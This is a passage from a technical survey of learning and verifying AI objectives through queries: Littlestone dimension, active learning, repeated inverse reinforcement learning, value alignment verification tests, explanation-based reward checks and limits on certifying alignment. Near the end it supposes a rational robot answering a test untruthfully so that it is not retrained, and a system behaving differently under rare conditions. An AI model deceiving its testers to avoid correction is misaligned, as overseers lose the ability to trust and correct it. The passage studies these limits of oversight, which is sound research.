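For some richer classes, no method of choosing reasonably sized proposals keeps the number of queries small. One example is the class of finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. Angluin proved that no learner can identify every automaton if the number and size of its equivalence queries may grow only polynomially with the size of the automaton. For every proposal of reasonable size, there is some string on which almost all the candidates disagree with it, so a counterexample there eliminates almost none of them. Membership queries alone also fail, because an automaton may accept only one string, and the learner may have to try exponentially many strings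 to find it. A learner who can use both kinds of query needs only polynomially many.

### Who does the searching

These results count exchanges between developer and overseer. Maass and Turan state that their measure ignores the learner's computation between proposals. It also ignores the overseer's effort to find a counterexample, which is nearly all the work in the robot example. Proposing "no exception" cuts the number of exchanges from over a million to one, but it only shifts the search to the overseer, who may still have to check all 1,048,576 situations if they have no idea where the exception is. A small number of exchanges therefore helps only if the overseer can find counterexamples easily, for instance because users run into them anyway.

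### The Littlestone dimension

In the one-exception class with n = 20, log₂ N is 20, but one objection is enough. The *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, gives the number of objections needed in the worst case for every class, provided that the developer may propose any objective, even one outside the class.

Picture an overseer who plans objections in advance as a tree. At the top is one input, with a branch for each possible verdict. Each branch leads to another input, and so on. For every path from top to bottom, some candidate must give exactly the verdicts along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the number of levels in the largest complete tree of this kind. With weight limits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 grams, the largest tree has two levels:

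| Carry a 2-gram parcel? | Second input | Carry it? | Candidate on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 grams | Yes | Limit of 3 |
| Yes | 3 grams | No | Limit of 2 |
| No | 1 gram | Yes | Limit of 1 |
| No | 1 gram | No | Limit of 0 |

Whatever the first proposal does with a parcel of 2 grams, the overseer can object that the opposite is right, and can do the same one level down the tree. A third level would need eight candidates, and there are fewer than that here, so the dimension is 2. With all 1,024 limits, the dimension is 10. In the one-exception class it is 1, because once the overseer says that a situation is the exception, only one candidate is left and that branch ends. If the weight limit could be any real number, the tree could go on forever, and no fixed number of objections would be enough.

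A developer who may propose anything can limit the overseer to d objections, where d is the dimension of the version space. For each input, the developer proposes the answer that would leave the candidates with the larger dimension. The two answers can't both leave a dimension of d, because joining their trees under that input would make a tree with d + 1 levels. Each objection therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and after d objections only one candidate remains. Counting the final correct proposal, d + 1 queries are always enough. Chase and Freitag (2019) give this proof in *Bounds in Query Learning* and also show that an adversarial overseer can force d + 1 queries.

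### Overseers who are not trying to be unhelpful

The bound of a million queries requires an overseer who always picks the least informative objection. Braverman and colleagues study a milder kind, which they call *symmetric*. Suppose the proposal is h and the intended objective is c. A symmetric overseer would choose the same counterexample, or choose it with the same probability, if h and c swapped roles. An overseer who draws inputs at random until one reveals a difference is symmetric, and so is one who works through a fixed list of tests.

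In the one-exception class, a wrong proposal differs from the intended objective in exactly two situations, the proposed exception and the real one. An overseer who picks one of the two at random reveals the real exception half the time, so the developer needs about two objections on average instead of a million.

Braverman and colleagues prove that for every finite class, the expected number of queries with a symmetric overseer is at most a constant multiple of the Littlestone dimension d, even if all proposals come from the class. On any counterexample, h and c give opposite verdicts, and by the tree argument at most one of those verdicts can leave the dimension at d. So if an objection to h is unlikely to lower the dimension when c is right, an objection to c is likely to lower it when h is right. By a standard theorem about two-player games, the developer can then choose among the candidates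 at random so that each objection lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, whichever candidate is right. The developer therefore needs about 2d objections on average. Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, had already proved a bound of 2d for randomly drawn counterexamples. With some symmetric overseers, every developer needs at least a constant fraction of d queries on average.

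Real overseers may well not be symmetric. Suppose the robot keeps the parcel in situation x but should keep it in situation y instead. Customers who complain only when they don't get their parcel will always complain about x. The developer then eliminates one candidate at a time, as with the unhelpful overseer.

Overseers often also withhold the right answer, as users do when they only flag a language model's bad responses. This makes no difference if only two verdicts are possible, because the other one must be right. Braverman and colleagues prove that with k possible verdicts, the expected number of queries grows at most in proportion to d·k·log k, and for some classes it does grow that fast. The bound is of little use for free text, where the number of possible responses is enormous.

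The guarantee also fails for infinite classes. Suppose the exception can be any whole number from 1 up, and the overseer draws the number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The Littlestone dimension is still 1. If the developer proposes 1 and the exception is 21, the overseer is about a million times more likely to draw 1 first, and will almost certainly object that 1 is ordinary. Later proposals have the same problem. For any number of queries, some exception is so rare that the developer will probably not find it. Chase and colleagues recover a bound roughly proportional to the dimension by assuming that the intended objective is itself drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which makes extremely rare exceptions unlikely. This assumption is hard to justify if somebody may have put the exception there on purpose.

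### Letting the learner choose the inputs

In *active learning*, the learner picks inputs and asks for the correct verdict, or *label*, on each, so nobody has to search for counterexamples. Learning theorists compare it with *passive learning*, in which the learner receives labels for randomly drawn inputs.

The standard example of success is finding a threshold, such as the weight limit. The learner asks about a parcel of 512 grams, then about 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and has found the limit after ten questions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that if we tolerate a wrong verdict on a random input with probability ε, passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, that is roughly a thousand labels versus ten.

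Similar methods exist for other classes. In *query by committee*, which Freund, Seung and colleagues analysed in 1997, the learner draws a few surviving candidates at random and asks for the label of an input on which they disagree. In *disagreement-based selection*, which goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994, the learner goes through a stream of unlabelled inputs and asks for the label of each one on which any two survivors disagree. It skips inputs on which all the survivors agree, because those labels cannot eliminate any candidate.

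How much this saves depends on the class. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, trace the difference to the *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some central candidate has, for each input, a rival that differs from it on that input and on no other in the set. If these were the only inputs, the learner could confirm the central candidate only by checking all of them, because each would be the only evidence against one rival.

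For weight limits, the star number is 2. The learner needs to check only the heaviest parcel the robot should carry and the lightest one it should refuse. For the robot with at most one exception, the star number is 1,048,576. The star has the flawless robot at its centre and one flawed robot for each situation.

Hanneke and Yang prove that, up to constant factors, the number of labels needed in the worst case is at least the smaller of s and 1/ε, and at most s·log(1/ε). When the star number s is small, choosing the inputs therefore reduces the number of labels exponentially. When it is infinite, choosing the inputs gives essentially no reduction in the worst case. The star number is infinite even for intervals, such as when the robot should carry parcels between a minimum and a maximum weight and both can be any real number. A very narrow interval is another hidden exception. If the interval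 must cover at least a tenth of the whole range, the star number is between 20 and 22, so an overseer who can argue that any exception must be wide needs far fewer tests.

| | Weight limit | At most one exception |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,024 | 1,048,577 |
| Objections needed at most, if any proposal is allowed | 10 | 1 |
| Chosen inputs needed in the worst case | 10 | 1,048,576 |

Thus, although a hidden exception is the hardest thing to find with tests the learner chooses, it is the easiest to learn from a perfect overseer's objections.

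An overseer also needs to know when to stop. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a result by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan that, for some objectives and input distributions, no active algorithm that determines how many labels it needs to reach a given accuracy can beat passive learning. A learner may reach the right answer early but still need many more labels to assure the overseer that it is right.

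Active learning has brought modest gains in practice. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that with few labels, it alone improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling. Artificially varying the training examples and also learning from unlabelled data improved results by up to 60%. Adding active learning to these methods improved results further.

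### Objections that are sometimes wrong

Under strict elimination, one mistaken objection can permanently remove the intended objective. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe assume instead that each response is correct with probability p, which is above one half, and may otherwise be anything, even deliberately misleading. The developer starts every candidate at a weight of 1. After each response, the developer multiplies the weights of the candidates that fit it by p and all other weights by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a candidate that conflicts with one response falls to a ninth of the weight of one that fits, but it can recover later. The developer chooses proposals as before, but uses the candidates' total weight instead of their number. Since the intended objective fits most of the responses, its share of the total weight tends to grow until it stands out. Finally, the developer proposes each leading candidate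 many times and settles on one that the overseer confirms at least half the time.

To find the intended objective with probability at least 1 − δ, this method needs an expected number of queries of at most

(1 − δ) · log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) + smaller terms,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures, in bits, how uncertain it is whether a response is correct. For the 1,024 weight limits with p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, H(p) is 0.469 and the main term is 0.95 × 10/0.531, or about 18. An overseer who is always right needs at most 10 objections. With p = 0.6 the main term rises to about 327. The smaller terms grow more slowly than log₂ N but could still be considerable for a class of this size.

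In the formula, mistakes are random and equally likely whatever the developer proposes. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe acknowledge that some mistakes may be far more common than others, for instance because a user never looks at items far down a ranking. If a user overlooks the same item every time, asking that user again doesn't help.

### When the intended objective is not among the candidates

Suppose the developer of the weight-limit robot has chosen the wrong class of candidates. The robot should carry parcels up to 600 grams, except those of exactly 250 grams, the weight of a battery it must not carry. Using binary search, the learner asks about 512, 768, 640, 576, 608, 592, 600, 604, 602 and 601 grams. All ten answers fit a limit of 600 grams, so that candidate survives and the answers give no sign of the error. The learner never asks about 250 grams, because every candidate left after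 the first answer allows that weight.

With equivalence queries, a perfect overseer would object to a limit of 600 by pointing to the battery, leaving no candidates. If the overseer mentions the battery earlier, the developer wrongly concludes that the limit is below 250 grams and keeps searching there until a later objection contradicts all the remaining candidates. Either way, majority vote leaves at most one of the 1,024 candidates after ten objections, so an eleventh proves that the class is wrong or that the overseer has made a mistake. The absence of an eleventh objection proves much less, since the overseer may not have found the battery.

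The weighted method can hide the problem by treating an objection that fits none of the leading candidates as one of the overseer's mistakes. It settles on a candidate that the overseer confirms at least half the time. An overseer who remembers the battery in only four checks out of ten would eventually accept a limit of 600 grams.

The developer could enlarge the class to allow any weight limit with at most one exception. This gives about a million candidates, so the bound on objections rises only from 10 to 20 when someone else finds the counterexamples. But a learner who has to pick the inputs may now need about a thousand labels instead of ten, since any of the 1,023 weights could be the exception.

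*Agnostic learning* drops the assumption altogether and looks for the best candidate in the class. If that candidate is wrong on a share η of inputs and the learner must come within ε of that error rate, the number of labels grows at least in proportion to (η/ε)², even if the learner chooses the inputs. The exponential savings therefore disappear once ε is much smaller than η. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that choosing the inputs still helps for every class. The main term in the number of labels is the one for passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to η. If the best candidate is wrong on a tenth of inputs, active learning needs roughly a tenth as many labels, up to a constant factor.

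Agnostic learning returns the best objective on the list, which may still be wrong in the cases that matter. If all weights are equally common, a limit of 600 grams is wrong on fewer than one parcel in a thousand, so it could easily be the best candidate. If the overseer accepted it, the robot would carry the battery.

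## Correcting and testing a learned reward function

A reward function gives numbers instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Its weights can usually take any value in a range, so no finite number of objections can narrow the candidates down to one. Eliminating candidates still works if the overseer tolerates a small loss, because the developer can then stop well before only one candidate is left.

### Silence or a demonstration

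Amin and colleagues apply elimination to a series of tasks. They call the problem *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*, where inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. The agent knows each task's reward R but not the person's lasting concerns θ, and it proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value under θ + R is within ε of the best possible, the person stays silent. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy. The results hold even if an adversary picks the tasks.

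Suppose θ consists of d weights between −1 and 1, one for each kind of discourtesy a parking car could commit. If the list x records how much of each thing a policy does, the policy's value is (θ + R)·x, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The agent keeps the remaining candidates inside an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, and handles each task as follows:

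1. It acts as if the centre c of the ellipsoid were the true θ, and proposes the policy x that is best under c + R.
2. If the person stays silent, it changes nothing.
3. If the person demonstrates x* instead, it keeps only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c)·(x* − x) is at least 0.
4. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half, which gives it a new centre.

The true θ always lies in the half that the agent keeps. The person objected because x* beats x by more than ε under θ + R, and the agent proposed x because x* does not beat x under c + R. Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels R and leaves (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

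For example, suppose a car has two unknown weights, one for boxing in another car and one for blocking a driveway. The centre is at (0, 0), so the car is indifferent to both. A task offers 0.3 points for a space that boxes in another car and nothing for a space further away, so the car takes the nearer space. If the true weight for boxing in is −0.8, the nearer space is worth −0.5, so the owner demonstrates parking further away. The car then discards every candidate with a positive weight for boxing in. The demonstration shows that the weight is below −0.3, but the algorithm only cuts through the centre, which is enough for the bound.

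With d = 10, each cut removes at least 4.4% of the ellipsoid's volume, and in general it multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The shrinking has to stop somewhere. The true θ satisfies the inequality with ε to spare, so a cut never removes a candidate whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and every later one contains a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio of these two volumes is (4√d/ε)^d, so the agent makes at most

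2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For ten weights and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,570.

Amin and colleagues also prove that every method makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Their adversary draws the weights at random and makes each task depend on just one of them. It sets the task reward so that the right choice changes at the midpoint of that weight's remaining range. The agent is then wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range. For ten weights and ε = 0.01, the proof guarantees only about 12 mistakes on average, far below 1,570.

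Later work has done better on a related problem, *online inverse linear optimisation*, in which the person demonstrates the best action in every round and researchers measure the agent's total loss instead of counting its mistakes. According to *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026), the earliest bound on the total loss grew with the square root of the number of rounds, and a bound from 2021 did not depend on the number of rounds but grew faster than exponentially with d. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives an efficient method whose total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and which tolerates slightly suboptimal demonstrations. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) shows that if the weights and the actions are vectors of length at most 1, the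 best achievable expected total loss is of order √d, however many rounds there are. Since each mistake adds more than ε to the total loss, the expected number of mistakes is then at most of order √d/ε, which grows more slowly with the number of weights than the ellipsoid bound, but faster as ε shrinks.

People usually see an agent do a task once rather than inspect its whole policy. In one version of the protocol, the person therefore objects to a single bad action and demonstrates from the state where it happened, because a demonstration from the start might never reach that state. The outcome of one demonstration also depends on chance, so the agent collects a batch before each cut. This increases the bound by a factor of order 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

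### Few mistakes do not identify the reward

The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when it makes them. If every task is the same, the agent can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while learning almost nothing else about θ. A car that has parked itself for a year without anyone complaining may still have the wrong weight for blocking driveways, if no otherwise good space has ever blocked one.

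Silence identifies the reward only if no possible task could produce another mistake, which is a much stronger condition. Amin and colleagues prove that every weight in the centre, c, is then within ε of the true one. If some weight were further off, an overseer could set the task reward to −c, and the agent would see a total reward of zero everywhere. Given a choice between doing the one thing with the wrong weight and doing nothing, the agent could pick either, and one of them would be a mistake. But the overseer has to know c and design the task. An overseer who waits for tasks to come along can't tell whether the condition holds.

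An agent that may choose its own tasks can identify θ quickly. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which every state offers a choice between staying and moving to a reference state worth 0. The person's demonstration shows whether θ + R is above or below 0 for each state. Suppose one state has a true weight of −0.8. With a task reward R of 0, the person leaves the state, so the weight is at most 0. With rewards of 0.5 and then 0.75, the person still leaves, so the weight is at most −0.75. With 0.875, the person stays, so the weight is at least −0.875. After seven demonstrations, the range is 2/128 wide and its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true weight. Seven demonstrations are enough for any number of states, because each one covers all states at once.

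If the agent can choose the task rewards but not the environment, the result depends on the environment. For example, if every space that blocks a driveway also boxes in a car to the same degree, no choice of rewards will separate the weights on those two features.

### A driving test for robots

An overseer with a finished robot may want to know only whether it is aligned. Brown and colleagues call checking this *value alignment verification* and compare it to a driving test, with a short list of questions that works for any robot. As before, a robot counts as aligned if all its optimal policies are also optimal for the human.

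They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same k features, with weights w for the human and w′ for the robot. In each state s, let a be an action that is best for the human and b a worse one. Let Φ(s, a) list how much of each feature to expect, with discounting, from taking a and then following the human's best policy. The difference Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b) is one row of a matrix Δ, which has a row for every such pair of actions. Multiplying a row by the human's weights gives what the human would lose by taking b, so every entry of Δw is positive. The robot passes if

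Δw′ > 0

in every entry as well. Each row defines a half-space of acceptable weights, and the robot's weights have to lie in all of them.

To see why this works, suppose the human has a single best action in every state. If a robot passes, then deviating from the human's policy in any one state would earn it less of its own reward. By a standard theorem, a policy is optimal if no deviation in a single state improves it, so the human's policy is optimal for the robot. It is also the only optimal policy, because each of these deviations makes the robot strictly worse off. Conversely, any aligned robot passes.

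The argument can break down if the human is indifferent between some options. Suppose the human values a parcel at 2 points if it goes to the customer and 1 point if it goes to the depot, where the robot can hand it to either of two clerks. For the robot, the customer is worth 1 point, the first clerk 3 and the second −3. The matrix is based on the robot following the human's policy at the depot, which might be to pick a clerk at random. The depot is then worth 0 on average, less than the customer, so the robot passes. But the robot would actually go to the depot and choose the first clerk. Brown and colleagues state their result for cases with ties too, but their proof does not cover this case. Asking the robot to choose between the customer and the first clerk would reveal the problem.

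### Two questions about an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the test with a robot on an island. The human's reward is 50 for the green goal cell, −1 for a white land cell and −50 for water. Many rows of Δ follow from other rows, and removing them leaves two questions: whether the robot prefers going to the goal over visiting more white cells, and whether it prefers walking over white cells to entering the water.

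A simplified version with invented distances has three routes:

| Route | Green cells | White cells | Water cells | Human's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 1 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| Wade to the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wander on land | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Subtracting the row for wandering from the row for walking gives (1, −1, 0), so the robot's reward for a green cell must be higher than for a white one. Subtracting the row for wading gives (0, 3, −1), so the total reward for three white cells must be higher than the reward for one water cell. A robot with weights of 10, −1 and −5 passes, although its weights are quite different from the human's. A robot with weights of 10, −1 and −2 fails. Its penalty for water is larger than for land, but not by enough to outweigh the benefit of the shorter route, so it would wade. A robot with zero reward everywhere also fails, because it has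 no strict preference.

How many questions the tester needs depends on what the robot can answer:

| The tester can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| The reward of a chosen state | At most k |
| The robot's estimates of long-term value | At most k(m + 1), if an action has at most m possible results |
| Preferences between trajectories | A number that grows logarithmically with the precision required, if the pairs are random |
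| Actions only | No finite number is enough |

The last row holds because a robot may act at random. Suppose it takes a wrong action in some state once in a thousand times. The robot may still give the right answer every time the tester asks what it would do there, no matter how often the tester asks. If the tester could read the probabilities of the robot's actions, one check in each state would be enough, but an environment with continuous states has infinitely many states to check.

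Brown and colleagues treat tests based on actions as heuristics. In small grid worlds with 50 randomly generated misaligned robots, questions about weights or preferences identified all of them. The best action-based method was nearly perfect but occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

### The driving experiment

Most people can't write down their reward function, so the tester must build the test from their preferences. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues used a program to show a person two trajectories at a time and ask which was better. They removed duplicate questions, questions where the two trajectories differed in value by less than ε, and questions whose answers followed from the other answers. A robot passed if it answered all the remaining questions the same way the person did.

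In the experiments with a simulated human, the researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the human on all the sufficiently clear questions in a pool of more than a thousand. By this standard, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the human had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers brought little improvement. The six questions predicted the answers to many others of the same kind, which is useful but doesn't show that the robot would drive well in every situation.

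A pilot study with real human preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, reached 72% accuracy at the best setting of ε. About half the robots were aligned, so guessing would have achieved roughly 50%. To decide whether a robot was aligned, the researchers judged whether one of its best trajectories seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a robot may drive well on one trajectory and badly in states it rarely reaches.

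### Two tests for every environment

The tests so far cover one environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who knows the human's reward and can build any environment needs only two tests to check a rational robot in all environments with the same states.

The tester scales the human's reward so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. In the two test environments, every other state offers a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. Suppose the human values a state at 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05. In one environment, the gamble in that state succeeds with probability 0.55, and the robot should stay. In the other, it succeeds with probability 0.65, and the robot should gamble. If the robot does both, it values the state between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own scale. The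 tester sets the probabilities for the other states in the same way.

If the error is at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, the loss is at most ε, because the discounted errors add up to at most ε/2 for the robot's policy and ε/2 for the human's. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the error bound is 0.05.

This is fewer than the seven demonstrations in the binary search because the tester already knows the number and only has to check that the robot's is close to it. But each test collects the robot's choice in every state, so with 1,000 states the two tests involve almost 2,000 answers. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent between all states, which could give all the right answers by luck.

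### What the tests take for granted

All these proofs assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under its own reward. This assumption lets a tester predict the robot's behaviour in new situations from a few answers. Trained systems can violate it, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran through the wall even though its own value estimates favoured the wall. A test can allow for slightly irrational robots by dropping questions with small differences in value, but this does not cover a robot that behaves quite differently under some rare condition.

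Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. They note that the features can be as complex as one likes, such as the output of a neural network, and that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain what a person does. The tester still has to know which features matter to the robot. Suppose a delivery robot prefers parcels with a red sticker, but the tester has never thought of stickers, so no row of Δ covers them. The robot can answer every question about distance, rain and dogs correctly, then leave a customer waiting while it looks for red stickers.

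The robot also has to answer truthfully, which rationality doesn't guarantee. A rational robot gives whatever answer maximises its own reward, and if failing the test leads to retraining, that may be the answer the tester wants to hear.

The people whose preferences define the test may make mistakes as well. Methods that infer a reward from human behaviour use a model of how people choose, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate that model has to be. It proves that if actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour and still lead to a badly wrong reward. The proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. But under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward's weights is at most proportional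 to the error in the model. The condition is roughly that if raising a weight has made an option less attractive, raising it further can't make the option attractive again. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition, but in experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a game called Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

### Choosing what to ask people

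The driving test relied on *active preference learning*, in which a program chooses the pairs of trajectories that people compare. The program in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) chose the pair whose answer would eliminate the most candidate reward weights on average. In a driving simulation, it learned the reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

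*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that the rule gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the person the same trajectory twice. The program finds useful questions only because its search tends to get stuck before it reaches that question. Even when the trajectories differ, people may not be able to tell them apart. If a robot's best speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits the candidates in half, but hardly anyone could answer the question.

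Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by *information gain*, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. If the two trajectories are identical, the program and the person are each uncertain by one bit, so the gain is zero. If half the candidates imply a confident "first" and the other half a confident "second", the program's uncertainty is still one bit but the person's is zero, so the gain is one bit. This method learned faster in simulations, and people who tried it with a real robot found the questions easier.

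The program stops when it would learn too little, on average, from any remaining question to justify asking it. This can leave a rare but serious error in place, so an overseer shouldn't mistake stopping for acceptance.

Newer methods need fewer questions, but still many. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many comparisons it takes to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10% in a simulated human–robot system. Choosing questions at random took 958 comparisons, choosing them by information gain took 563, and a newer rule called boundary lookahead took 413. When answers were noisier, every method needed more questions, but choosing them well made a bigger difference.

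### Asking the robot to explain its reward

A preference shows which option the robot ranks higher, but the robot may rank it higher for the wrong reason. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduced REVEALE, a method that checks these reasons. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own. A reward for stopping for "pedestrians with dogs" fits the data as well as the intended reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs.

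The tester picks a situation from the training data and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car reports how much each feature contributes. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a 2024 paper by the same researchers, gives an example in which the combination of pedestrian and dogs contributes 0.5 and dogs alone only 0.15. This suggests that the car may not stop for a stray dog, a case the tester has never shown it. If the tester rejects the explanation, the car offers another, based on a different reward that fits the data, and the tester says which is better. The car updates its reward and tries again until the tester approves all its explanations.

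If the reward is linear and the tester can supply the correct explanation, one explanation is enough, because it consists of the reward's weights. Asking the tester to compare explanations is more realistic. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that if the explanations are random, each comparison halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven comparisons remove 99% of its volume. With ten weights, however, a region with 1% of the volume can still be 63% as wide as the original in every direction.

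In tests on five small simulated problems, the results depended heavily on the type of explanation. In the problem involving dogs, the best possible average reward was −2.00. Learning from ranked trajectories alone achieved −4.19, and adding comparisons of explanations raised this to −2.01. Explanations that showed how strongly a feature mattered, but not whether its effect was good or bad, achieved −15.6, which was worse than using no explanations. In a non-linear problem based on CoinRun, comparing explanations brought the average to 29.11 out of a possible 29.34, but the worst run scored only 17.7.

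Mahmud and colleagues object that value alignment verification can detect a wrong reward but can't repair it, and that it only checks situations that occur in training. The second objection is fair for tests built from a single environment, but not for the two tests that cover all environments. Their own method needs a tester who can recognise a correct explanation, and the future work listed in their 2024 paper includes guarantees that allow for a tester's mistakes.

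### Neural reward models

Developers of language models often train a neural network to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward in further training. The assumption of honest answers is easier to meet for such a *reward model*, because a tester can run it on any two responses and read the scores directly. The language model trained on those scores may have learned a different objective, so this check doesn't cover it.

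The bounds on the number of questions are less useful for neural reward models. If the last layer of a reward model combines 4,096 features linearly and the features stay fixed, the ellipsoid bound for ε = 0.01 is about 340 million mistakes. The lower bound is more encouraging, at about 5,000. But training usually changes the features too, and then neither bound applies. Elimination also becomes less strict. In the neural version of REVEALE, Mahmud and colleagues replace it with a penalty for disagreeing with the tester, so the network can keep a rejected explanation if changing it would increase the loss too much elsewhere. Training on counterexamples has the same weakness.

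Choosing good questions carries over better. Measuring information gain requires sampling many plausible rewards, which is easy for a handful of weights but hard for a whole network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, therefore vary a network's weights along only 200 directions and update their estimate after each answer. With 60 questions on each of 12 simulated control tasks, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as training several networks side by side. Agents trained on the resulting rewards did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the true reward. The networks were small and the answers were simulated, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models. For models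 of that size, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a way of choosing pairs of responses. Its bound on the number of labels adapts to how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier bounds mostly covered only the worst case.

When Zhou and Biyik used answers from many different people, none of the methods predicted those answers well. Their method assumes a single set of preferences, as do the ellipsoid algorithm and the driving test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid this assumption by treating the intended objective as a large population of separate requirements, each with its own threshold. A system trained on a sample of these requirements has a guarantee for unseen ones from the same population. Someone still has to decide which requirements belong in the population, and the guarantee doesn't cover any left out.

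## Whether finitely many queries can prove equivalence

The driving test could certify a robot with a short list of questions because Brown and colleagues had assumed that the robot's reward was a weighted sum of known features. Without an assumption of that kind, a short argument suggests that no list of questions is long enough:

1. The overseer can make only finitely many queries, so some inputs remain untested.
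2. Whichever inputs the overseer tests, the hypothesis class contains a rival that agrees with the intended objective on all of them and differs from it on some other input.
3. A system that has learned this rival gives the same answers to every query as a system that has learned the intended objective.
4. So a system can pass every test even though the two objectives are not equivalent.

The argument depends on the second premise, although the first sounds decisive. If the class contains only weight limits, testing the heaviest parcel the robot should carry and the lightest one it should refuse rules out every rival, even though almost every weight remains untested. For the delivery robot with at most one exception, however, the second premise holds until the overseer has tested every situation.

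Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, builds an impossibility theorem on this argument. A checking procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it certifies every aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three. A tractable procedure makes finitely many queries, and for any finite set of queries, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers. A sound procedure has to reject both, so it isn't complete. The existence of such a pair is the second premise again, which Agarwal assumes without proof. Agarwal defends it by arguing that if a finite set of inputs could certify alignment, alignment would amount to passing a test, and a system could behave arbitrarily on all other inputs. That is true only if nothing is known about how the system's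 answers on different inputs are related. In the weight-limit robot's case, enough was known that its answers on two parcels settled what it does with all the others.

Agarwal's own example has the same weakness. A system outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that lies above its threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A tester can't tell a system with a threshold of 0.04 from one with a threshold of 0.06 without asking about a number between the two. But a tester who knows the standard can ask about 0.05, and that one query sorts every system correctly except the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05, which is aligned but outputs 0. Agarwal also proves that any n queries leave a range of aligned systems, at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, without a certificate, but in that proof the standard is chosen after the tester has committed to the queries.

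### How large a certificate has to be

The *specification number* of an objective is the size of its smallest certificate. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the *teaching dimension* of a class as the largest specification number of any member, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs for the hardest objective in the class.

The flawless delivery robot has a specification number of 1,048,576, one test for each possible exception. Each flawed robot has a specification number of 1, because the one test it fails rules out every other candidate. The average over the class is therefore about 2. *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* (Lee, Servedio and Wan) studies averages of this kind because many interesting classes contain the case with no exceptions along with every case with exactly one, which always makes their worst case as large as the number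 of inputs. The low average doesn't help an overseer who hopes to accept the flawless robot, because proving that robot flawless still takes all 1,048,576 tests.

Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class has the largest possible teaching dimension, removing one member reduces that dimension to 1. Here that member is the flawless robot. If everyone knew that the robot had a flaw, a single example would identify the flaw, although somebody would still have to find that example.

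### Exceptions that depend on only a few features

Suppose now that any flaw depends on at most two of the robot's 20 features. For example, the robot might fail whenever there is both rain and a dog, or whenever the gate is closed. The 20 features form 190 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 760 combinations. The overseer needs a set of tests that together cover all 760. Software testers call such a set a *covering array*, and here it needs only eight tests.

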